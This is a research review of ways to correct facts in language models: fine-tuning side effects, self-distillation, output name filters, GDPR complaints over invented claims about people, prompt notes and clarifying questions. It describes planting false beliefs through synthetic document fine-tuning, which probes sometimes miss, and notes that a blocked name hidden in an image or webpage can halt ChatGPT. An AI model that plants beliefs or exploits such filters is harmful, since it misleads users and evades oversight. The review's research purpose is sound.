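
The loss falls whenever the right answer becomes more likely, whatever the reason. Suppose a training set contains questions about the jobs of 100 little-known people, 60 of whom are actors. The model could learn 100 separate facts, but it could also lower its loss by giving "actor" a higher probability after any question about a job. That habit would also affect answers about people whose jobs the model had already learned.

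### Training that draws attention away from the name

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) showed that such a habit can form even when every training answer is true and the model has seen every fact in pretraining. Whether the habit forms depends on how well the model has stored the facts.

They explain this using a single-layer transformer. The model divides its attention between the name and the wording of the question, and each gives a score to every possible answer. The *salience* of a fact is the score that the name alone gives to the right answer. If attention to the name falls too low, the wording determines the answer, which is then generic. The model needs more attention on the name to recall a less salient fact.

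Each step of fine-tuning shifts attention according to the sign of

s − p

Here s is the right answer's score from the name minus the average, weighted by the model's current probabilities, of all answers' scores from the name. The same calculation for the wording gives p. If s − p is negative, attention moves from the name to the wording, which affects every question with the same wording, whatever its subject.

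The formula has an awkward consequence for shared names. In an invented example, "Cardinals" gives "St. Louis" a score of 4 and "Glendale" a score of 1, the wording gives each city 2, and the model's current probabilities are 0.9 for St. Louis and 0.1 for Glendale. If the training answer is "Glendale", then

s − p = [1 − (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1)] − [2 − 2] = −2.7

The correction therefore lowers attention to the name, for other teams as well. If the training answer were "St. Louis", s − p would be +0.3 and attention to the name would rise. Correcting many facts about the rarer bearers of shared names could make a model answer such questions with whichever city is most common for a sports team. Ghosal and colleagues assume one right answer for each name and question, so this example extends their theory beyond the case they analysed.

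They tested the idea on real models with three kinds of question from PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. Every training answer was "USA" for a country, "soccer" for a sport or "actor" for an occupation. One training set used popular subjects, such as the actor Vanessa Angel, and the other used obscure ones, such as Edwin Wallock. The test questions all had other answers, so a habit of saying "actor" could only cause errors. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the model trained on popular subjects did better on less popular ones.

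Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern on three wider benchmarks. Training on the less familiar half of the data gave lower accuracy than training on the more familiar half, by 6% on PopQA, 4% on EntityQuestions (questions made from Wikipedia facts) and 7% on history questions from MMLU. The paper's summary gives the loss as 5–10%. On the history questions, Llama scored 61.4% after training on the familiar half, 55.6% after the unfamiliar half and 58.8% after both, so adding the unfamiliar questions to the familiar ones lowered its score. On PopQA and EntityQuestions, training on a random half of the data did nearly as well as training on the familiar half, which suggests that including some well-known facts can offset much of the harm.

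These losses are differences between two fine-tuned models, so they don't show that training on obscure facts is worse than no training. In the controlled test, the original model scored 20.1%, lower than either fine-tuned version. The evidence about attention is stronger in the theory than in the real models. Llama attended less to the subject's name after training on obscure facts, but the researchers didn't restore that attention to see whether the right answers returned.

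### New facts at the expense of old ones

Ghosal and colleagues studied facts that a model has stored weakly, but a correction may contain a fact that the model has never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Google's PaLM 2-S using ten prompts with different worked examples and sorted questions by how reliably it answered them. It answered some questions correctly with every prompt and others with only some. For a third group, the right answer appeared only when the model sampled tokens at random. If the right answer never appeared, they classed the fact as unknown.

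They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it did so. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training set.

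When the training set contained only unknown facts, the model at first still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best, but after 50 passes through the data this fell to 55.8%. Stopping early avoided most of this damage, but the model had by then learned few of the unknown facts. Early stopping is therefore well suited to teaching a style of answering but poorly suited to correcting facts.

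Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also reduced the damage. In a test with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of the full set right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the ordinary version, which answered everything.

This study used short answers and a single model that is now obsolete. Its results also qualify the advice to train on famous facts. Overall accuracy was 40.5% after training only on the facts the model knew best, and 43.6% after training on facts it knew less reliably. The two studies are compatible, since the more familiar half of a dataset may contain both the facts a model knows best and those it knows less reliably.

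Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Its recall of the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new training data helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial collapse.

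Zucchet and colleagues explain the losses differently from Ghosal and colleagues. Attention patterns changed little during this fine-tuning, and a simple network without attention showed the same losses. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute them to the feed-forward blocks, where new associations corrupt old ones. The two explanations may apply to different situations. Zucchet and colleagues taught new facts in familiar sentences, whereas Ghosal and colleagues taught a new question format using facts the model had already seen. A developer who corrects facts with question-and-answer pairs may be teaching new facts and a new format at once.

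### Adding up to 3,000 facts to Llama 3.1

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know. They retested it on about 21,000 questions. The model learned the new facts almost perfectly when trained on up to 500, and learned 98% of them when trained on 3,000.

Other answers got worse. After the model learned ten new facts, 24.5% of the test facts moved to a less reliable category and 2.1% to a more reliable one. Of the 2,732 questions the model had originally answered correctly every time, there were 409 that it now never answered correctly. It also repeated itself more, naming the French town of Alençon 9,393 times, while the original model's most common answer had appeared 661 times.

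The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions. Learning a single new fact cut these refusals by about three-quarters, and most of the models that learned more facts almost never refused. Every training example had an answer, so the models learned a habit of always giving one. For questions about a shared name, the lost refusals could include replies saying that the model can't find the person asked about.

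Mixing in known facts helped in some cases. When the model was trained on ten new facts, adding ten known facts for each new one cut the share of facts that got worse from 24.5% to 15.8%. But with 500 new facts, the same mixture raised that share from 19.5% to 21.3%, and with 3,000 the model learned only 48% of the new facts in the time allowed. Adding rewordings of the new questions sped up learning but didn't reliably protect old facts. Pletenev and colleagues used the smallest possible LoRA addition and ran nearly all their tests on one model, so a different set-up might do less damage.

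### Learning in two stages

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found a way to fine-tune a model while keeping most of the facts it already knew. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts that it had known reliably before fine-tuning. The table gives the results as percentages.

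| What the training changes | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward blocks only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All weights, with known facts only | – | 95.8 |

Training a model only on facts it already knows, or training only its attention weights, is a good way to teach it to answer questions without harming what it knows. Replacing the training answers with the model's own and removing claims it is unsure of are versions of the same idea, according to *Stick to What You Know* (2026). None of these methods can correct what a model knows, because they work by preventing it from learning new facts.

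To add new facts, Kaplan and colleagues split the training into two stages. The model first trains on known facts for one pass, which teaches it the question format. The software saves a frozen copy. The model then trains on known and new facts together, with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's probabilities and the model's. The researchers call this method *self-distillation*. It cut the loss of old facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. The penalty seems to matter more than the order of training. In a related test, the model still lost about 10 points when the researchers kept its weights, instead of its predictions, close to those of an early copy. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, showed similar trends.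 When the researchers fine-tuned the small Qwen model on ordinary instructions, self-distillation cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

They also tested why the old facts disappear, and the answer bears directly on names. They taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names cost 39 points of accuracy on real places, and the codes cost at most 4. With 10,000 facts and four degrees of resemblance, the loss rose steadily:

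| Similarity to real cities inside the model | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.45 (codes) | 2.1 |
| 0.58 | 3.8 |
| 0.64 | 7.2 |
| 0.71 (realistic names) | 10.3 |

A limit on the model's total storage would not explain this, because every group had the same number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues propose that a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to the overlap between the two names' keys, the same rule that applies to weight edits.

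The keys for two teams called the Cardinals can be identical, so they overlap far more than the keys for Bergadena and Milan do. Fine-tuning on one team's city should therefore be especially likely to change the model's answer about the other's, though none of these studies tested a pair with the same name. Self-distillation might not prevent this, because it compares predictions only on the training questions. Including the same question about the other team, with its correct answer, would be a sensible precaution, because using the word that distinguishes the teams would then lower the training loss.

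A model may also store a correction in a form it can't easily recall. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) studies this problem with a different two-stage design. The first stage trains one model on facts in five kinds of request, and another on the same facts only as statements. The second stage trains both on identical statements of new facts, so any difference in how they recall the new facts must come from the first stage.

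### Teaching a fact through invented documents

People usually learn where a team plays from match reports, tickets and road signs that all depend on the fact, rather than from one sentence repeated many times. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* imitates this by training a model on thousands of invented texts in which a claim is true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied the method using false claims, because a model that adopts one must have got it from the training.

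The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds, including background and consequences. A language model proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the documents. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these, each about 500 tokens long, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Every invented document began with a marker that the training did not teach the model to produce. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the new claim in reply to unrelated questions. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim.

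Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth*, meaning how far a claim taught by further training behaves like knowledge from pretraining. One such claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having a second model argue against it for four turns. Finally, they used *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal vectors to classify statements as true or false.

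The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd. The model used the plausible ones much like real knowledge, applying them in indirect tasks and usually keeping to them when challenged. In a separate test with Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. The model's output would mention 350°F as the usual advice and still give 450°F as the answer. Probes trained specifically to find the implanted falsehoods in a smaller model missed all the claims about events after that model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

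Models accepted absurd claims less consistently. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probes also detected the less plausible claims. The probability that the original model assigned to a claim was a fairly good predictor of how firmly training would establish it.

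Training on rewordings of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well when the model had to apply the claim. The rewordings mostly taught the model to repeat an answer rather than use the fact, which fits Zhang, Li and Wu's results with plain statements.

The alternatives did worse. A persuasive prompt led the model to use a claim but not to defend it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to accept facts listed in its prompt improves on this, but the model still abandons them more easily than after synthetic document fine-tuning. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly every test, but the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence edits, so the comparison doesn't show how it handles one simple correction.

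A true correction about a little-known team should resemble the plausible claims, since few documents contradict it. The training documents could also name the sport every time and describe both teams correctly. That would supply the varied clues missing from one-sided text, the imbalance behind the overshadowing law. But Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated claims, and the belief tests don't measure whether true facts about similar subjects survive. A model could pass those tests on a corrected fact about one team after losing a fact about the other.

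### Side effects on distant subjects

A test of neighbouring facts would still miss some of what fine-tuning changes. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5 32B on about 100 examples each, all asking for the model's favourite sports team. One version always named a team from the American South, and the other a team from a coastal state. Terry then asked both versions for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political subjects, expecting the southern version to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

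Both versions changed, but not in that way. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while both new versions sometimes gave 1. They often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the original gave 5. The two new versions gave similar answers to most questions and had no consistent political leaning. They supported both gun rights and abortion more than the original did.

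The teams' regions therefore can't explain much of the change. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the model to state opinions, which the original usually said it didn't have, or made it less coherent. When asked to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the southern version once replied that it should have been 9. The experiment used only one training run for each set of teams and made no comparison with harmless preferences outside sport, such as favourite colours. The result is good evidence that narrow training can change a model's answers on unrelated topics, but weak evidence that training it to prefer certain teams also teaches it political beliefs associated with them.

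Terry also describes an earlier study in which training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it act in general as if it came from the nineteenth century. This change is easier to understand, because old names are a clue to when a text was written. The model seems to have learned what sort of writer would use them. Correcting one modern fact about a bird might not have a similar effect, because a single fact gives little evidence about the writer. The model may also have kept its modern knowledge while acting as if it came from the nineteenth century.

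Training on true data doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible answers about economics, all with a right-wing slant, shifted its replies on subjects such as environmental regulation. Targeted weight edits may have the same problem. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) found an average of 41 differences in behaviour after knowledge editing on one set of questions. A test of single-word answers would miss most of them.

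How far a trained behaviour spreads may at least be predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models showed a behaviour in the domain of their training and in other domains. Across Qwen and Llama models, the two rates roughly followed one line:

z(other domains) = a + b × z(training domain)

The function z converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a were −1 and b were 1, a behaviour that appeared 84% of the time in its own domain would appear 50% of the time elsewhere. Reducing the rate in its own domain to 50% would reduce the rate elsewhere to 16%. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread to other domains mainly by teaching the intended behaviour less well.

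Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour spread less, for the same amount of learning, when they trained only the later layers. They studied behaviour rather than facts, and the same choice could work poorly for correcting a fact. Zhang, Li and Wu traced the more flexible knowledge to the lowest layers, so leaving those layers untrained might stop a correction from spreading to distant subjects, but also from reaching related answers that should change.

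## Corrections that leave the weights alone: filters, prompts and clarifying questions

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not tell them who David Mayer was. It would begin a reply, then delete the text and display "I'm unable to produce a response." It also stopped at the names Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, Guido Scorza and Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom it had falsely linked to bribery.

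Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before it reaches the user. The names caused no errors in the version that OpenAI sells to developers, so the model could still write them. 404 Media reported that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also produced the error. This fits a filter on the output, because a correct reply would contain the name.

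OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information to protect people's privacy. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), it later added that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and it lifted the block on Mayer. It did not explain why the other five names were blocked. Ars Technica had encountered the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, a few months after OpenAI agreed to filter out false statements about him. It infers that the other names were also blocked after complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI blocked Scorza's name in response to a request to delete his data, but regards all such explanations, including Ars Technica's, as speculation.

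A filter like this checks only whether certain characters appear, so it treats everyone with the name alike. If 1,000 people are called David Mayer and one has asked for removal, the filter wrongly blocks answers about the other 999. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list with a David Mayer on it. The filter can also miss other forms of a person's name. Some users thought the block was meant for David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild". He said he had made no request.

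Another candidate was a historian called David Mayer, who died in 2023. Official agencies had confused him with a Chechen terrorist who used his name as an alias. No evidence links the block to him, but his case shows why a name filter is a poor fix for mistaken identity. The filter could have stopped ChatGPT from repeating the mistake only by stopping it from mentioning the historian at all.

Filters also create a new way to interfere with a chatbot. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type in an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

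### The noyb complaints

OpenAI's reliance on filters became a legal issue in April 2024, when the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was not possible. OpenAI could filter responses to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

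The second complaint concerned a more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. He had never been accused of a crime, but the reply correctly stated that he has three sons and comes from Trondheim. Nothing in noyb's *Complaint* (2025) suggests that the story was true of another man with his name, so ChatGPT seems to have invented it.

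noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model until its answers about Holmen are accurate. For a private person, an accurate answer would usually be that the model has no information. Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts could work against this, since teaching Llama 3.1 a single new fact made it refuse far fewer questions. Training examples that refuse would be a better fit, though they might also spread to other people.

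In practice, the false story stopped because ChatGPT began to search the web when users asked about people. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer. noyb objects that the false information may still be in the model, and that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shows to users. OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that online search had since improved accuracy.

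Another case shows why OpenAI finds it hard to look up what it holds on a person. Someone who complained through the Dutch regulator had asked for all the personal data used to train its models. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data has no index by person and does not link information to identities. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but had found no trace of this person's. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. An email address works as a search term because it normally belongs to one person, whereas a search for "David Mayer" would return text about everyone with that name.

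Regulators have settled little so far. A European task force on ChatGPT concluded that OpenAI's measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as ITPro reported. Italy fined the company €15 million in November 2024 for several violations, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land (2026). Both noyb complaints have moved to the Irish regulator. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the birth-date complaint as pending in late 2025, and noyb listed Holmen's as pending in November 2026.

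Applying the accuracy rule also requires first settling the legal question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all. Meyerdierks and Jansen think this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional (*When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, October 2026). ChatGPT's account of Holmen, which included his real home town and a specific prison sentence, would be hard to present as fiction.

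OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside Europe, as quoted by ConductAtlas, now lets people request "a correction or removal of the information" when output is false. The company may not be able to change a single fact in the weights, but a filter or a search result could satisfy many of these requests.

### Corrections in the prompt

The web search that helped Holmen is a broad form of *in-context editing*, which corrects a model by putting the right fact in its prompt. A weight edit replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′, so the model answers according to

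p(answer | question; θ′)

In-context editing keeps θ and adds a note:

p(answer | note, question; θ)

Without the note, the model gives every answer exactly the same probability as before, which no weight edit can guarantee. In 2023 Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, compared putting facts in a prompt to taking an exam with open notes. He said that OpenAI generally does not recommend fine-tuning to teach a model facts.

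In the ripple-effect tests, a note in the prompt did less damage than ROME, a weight-editing method, to other facts about the edited subject. But a note can affect unrelated answers while it is in the prompt. When Wu and colleagues used worked examples to rename a picture, the examples affected unrelated answers too.

A note has an advantage with shared names because it can change the preferred reading without changing any facts. "In this conversation, 'Cardinals' means the Arizona football team" contradicts no stored fact about either team. Because the note comes before the question, it can also affect the name's vector in the question. Type hints such as "the company Jaguar" had a similar effect, but they did not fix every case, and a note probably wouldn't either.

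The correction works only while the note is in the prompt. A new conversation starts without it, and in a long one the software may drop it to make room for newer text. Including every note in every prompt soon takes much more computation, since 3,000 corrections of 20 tokens each would add 60,000 tokens. The software therefore has to select the relevant notes, and a search for "Cardinals" could bring a correction about the football team into a question about baseball.

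Other text in the prompt can also cancel a correction. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected most of the documents it otherwise followed when the prompt warned it about errors and told it to use its own knowledge. Models also abandoned the claims that Slocum and colleagues put in a prompt when challenged. The claims in both studies were false, so models might be less likely to abandon a true correction. Easy reversal is partly an advantage for a fact such as a football team's head coach, because the developer only has to edit one line when the coach changes again.

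### Rewriting the question

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2024), in *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?*, give the example "What is the home stadium of the Cardinals?" The question doesn't specify which of two teams it means, so if the model knows both stadiums, there is no fact to correct. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches with human rewrites that make each meaning explicit. They asked each question in four forms. The first was the original. For the second, the model rephrased the question to begin with "what" and to specify what it was asking about. For the third, the model added background information, which lengthened the average question from about 9 words to 127. The fourth was the human rewrite.

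The scores measure how similar in meaning the answers were to the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They are not percentages of correct answers.

| Form of the question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| As asked | 0.759 | 0.692 |
| Rephrased by the model | 0.778 | 0.707 |
| Background added by the model | 0.789 | 0.710 |
| Human rewrite | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that simple prompts can help with ambiguity. The gains are small, however, and may come partly from a difference in the information given to the model. The prompts for both kinds of automatic rewriting included the year, 2018, when the reference answers were current, but the prompt for the original questions didn't. The year alone would help with a question about who holds an office. The sample was also less ambiguous than it sounds, since 879 of the 1,000 questions had only one listed answer.

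The human rewrites did much better because they contained information that the model could not work out. A rewrite that specifies "Arizona Cardinals in the NFL" settles which team the question is about, whereas a model rewriting the question has to guess. Keluskar and colleagues found that added background sometimes pointed to the wrong meaning and made the answer worse. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on 50 ambiguous questions with their answers didn't help either (0.626, compared with 0.643 without it), and more training on stadiums could not show the model which team a particular user has in mind.

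### Asking the user

The user knows which person they mean, so the model can ask. Entrepreneur reported that after OpenAI lifted its block on the name David Mayer, ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more details. Asking protects everyone who shares the name while still allowing the model to answer questions about any of them.

*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) introduced 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question in a fixed form, such as "Which sport: baseball or American football?" For 100 of the ambiguous questions, three people each chose between answering a clarifying question and getting a list of all the answers. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33, with no majority in the other 8. All three preferred the list only when the question had at most three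 meanings. All 100 questions were ambiguous, so the test doesn't show how people react to unnecessary clarifying questions.

The detector in the same paper caught 60.7% of the ambiguous questions, but only 61.9% of the questions it flagged were ambiguous, so it would often have led to unnecessary clarifying questions. A second approach had a model predict answers first and flagged a question only if there was more than one. It caught just 24.1% of the ambiguous questions. If a model strongly favours one reading of an ambiguous name, it may produce only one answer, and this approach then misses the ambiguity.

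Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, propose a method, ShaQ, that should be less vulnerable to this. It also finds which words are ambiguous. One language model marks the doubtful phrases and another writes possible meanings for each. A third answers the question several times under every combination of meanings, and a fourth groups answers that mean the same thing. The method then calculates

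ambiguity = H(answers) − average H(answers once the meanings are fixed)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Suppose "Cardinals" has two equally likely meanings, and the model always answers "St. Louis" for one and "Glendale" for the other. The combined answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and specifying the meaning reduces it to 0, so the ambiguity is 1 bit. This method detects the ambiguity even if the model would always answer "St. Louis" to the original question, as long as the list of meanings includes the football team.

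When a question has several doubtful phrases, ShaQ divides the total among them using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Take "When did the Cardinals win their first title?", where "title" might mean a league title or a national one. In an invented example, clarifying the team alone removes 0.6 bits, clarifying the title alone removes 0.2, and clarifying both removes 1.0. The team's share is the average of what it removes when clarified first and when clarified second:

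½ × 0.6 + ½ × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.7

The title gets the remaining 0.3, so the software should ask about the team.

ShaQ's results on AmbigQA are modest. With GPT-4, it scored an ambiguous question higher than an unambiguous one 65.8% of the time; guessing would get 50%. Using newer models for the answering and grouping steps did not improve this. ShaQ's F1 score, which combines the share of ambiguous questions found with the share of flagged questions that are ambiguous, was 70.4. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a simpler variant scored 67.8 while ranking questions no better than chance. ShaQ did better, at 77.7%, on a separate test of ambiguous sentences.

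Lee and colleagues also had a language model play a user who revises a question after seeing the scores. With ShaQ's scores, the model changed 5.5 words on average, compared with 6.5 to 7.5 for the other methods, but the entropy of the answers fell by only about a tenth. A simulated user has no real intention to express, so this is weak evidence of whether people would get the answer they wanted.

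### When to ask and when to guess

Let p be the probability that the model's preferred reading is the one the user meant, W the cost of a wrong answer and A the cost of asking. Guessing has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, so asking is better when

(1 − p)W > A

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a clarifying question (W = 10, A = 1), the model should ask whenever p is below 0.9. If 95% of users mean the baseball team, the penalty for guessing averages 0.5, which is lower than the penalty of 1 for asking, so the model should guess. If only 70% do, the average penalty for guessing rises to 3, and the model should ask.

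The model also has to detect the ambiguity, and a poor detector can make things worse. Judging by its scores, the 2023 detector flagged about a third of the clear questions. The table applies its error rates to 1,000 questions, assuming that p = 0.7 for the ambiguous ones and that the model answers correctly once the meaning is clear.

| Policy | Cost if 10% are ambiguous | Cost if 50% are ambiguous |
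|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 300 | 1,500 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ask when the 2023 detector flags a question | about 480 | about 1,060 |
| Ask only when the question is ambiguous | 100 | 500 |

When few questions are ambiguous, using the detector is worse than never asking for clarification, because it interrupts about 300 people whose questions were clear. When many are ambiguous, it is slightly worse than always asking. The penalties are invented and a better detector would change the result, but false alarms matter more when ambiguity is rarer.

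For everyday questions, the model can guess and say which bearer of the name it means. A user who wanted the football stadium and reads "The St. Louis baseball Cardinals play at Busch Stadium" can see the mistake and ask again. If that lowers W from 10 to 2, the total for never asking is 60 in the first column and 300 in the second, lower than for even a perfect detector. This works only if the reader can recognise the wrong bearer. An employer who looks up Jeffery Battle and reads about a terrorism conviction may not know that there are two men, and Battle is the one harmed by the mistake.

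## Whether knowledge can be kept apart from reasoning

A note in the prompt can supply a fact, but the model still has to work out the answer. If a model could get every fact this way, developers could keep its knowledge in an ordinary database and correct entries without changing the weights. The model would then have to reason well with very little knowledge stored in its weights.

### What memory adds to a score

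When a model answers a hard question correctly, it may have worked the answer out or remembered it. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, separate these two cases by asking the same question in two worlds. They used a language model to turn 161,000 Wikidata facts into about 6,300 linked pages, each with one version that uses real names and another that uses invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

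One question asks for the namesake of the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born, which is George Vancouver. In the invented world, Derek Veylan was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. Both versions take the same two steps, but a model can answer only the real one from memory. The difference in performance is the *knowledge advantage gap*:

KA = P(real names) − P(invented names)

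Without any documents, the six models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and almost nothing on the invented ones. A single search before answering raised both scores but widened the gap between them, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models alternated between searching and reasoning, the gap was narrower than without documents, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini.

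The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied all the necessary pages, mixed with some irrelevant ones. The models then did as well with invented names as with real ones, or better, possibly because they had no memorised facts about the invented names to interfere. So the difficulty in the invented world was mostly finding the pages. The search software, which used GPT-5-mini to index the pages, found fewer of the right ones when the names were unfamiliar.

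Knowledge played a larger role in a second task, where the model had to get from one page to another by following links, within 30 steps. When it could see only the links, the gap was about 30 points for GPT-5-mini and the Kimi K2 models and about 20 for the others. Adding the text of each page narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini. On the way to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area, one model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini brought in outside names like this in 48% of its steps without page text and 35% with it, so part of its plan came from memory.

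The invented world removes only facts about named things. It still has universities, cities and births, and a model still needs general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors. The results therefore show that models can read and combine documents without stored facts about the people and places in them, but not that they could do so without general knowledge.

### Fast answers and slow answers

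Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to divide the two by varying how long a model could think. They gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In the fast condition, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the slow condition, it wrote out its reasoning first. They define

knowledge = fast accuracy

reasoning = slow accuracy − fast accuracy

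Qwen 3B scored 60.9% on the MMLU exam when answering fast and 63.0% when answering slowly, so its knowledge score is 60.9 and its reasoning score is 2.1. The reasoning score is small because correcting wrong answers added 14.1 points, but changing right answers to wrong ones removed 12.0.

Across the 15 models, slow answers scored an average of 19.0 points higher in mathematics and 3.0 points lower in political science. This is plausible, since writing out the steps helps with a calculation but can't supply a missing fact.

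The method is still a poor way to divide knowledge from reasoning. With four options, guessing alone would score about 25%, and the method would count those correct answers as knowledge. The paper's own example of a fast answer is a problem about assigning 20 courses to ten professors, two each. The model chose the right option, 20!/2¹⁰. The method counts this answer as knowledge whether the model recognised a familiar type of problem, worked something out inside its layers or guessed.

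The method could also make the opposite mistake and count a recalled fact as a product of reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that rewording a trivia question can bring out a fact that a model failed to give at first, and written reasoning may do the same.

Slow answers added 27.6 points in mathematics for Qwen 7B but only 13.9 for Qwen 32B. The larger model probably gained less because its fast answers were already better, leaving fewer errors for the written steps to correct. If the gain measured reasoning alone, the larger model would reason half as well as the smaller one. The measure is useful for deciding when to let a model write out its reasoning, but it doesn't isolate the ability to reason.

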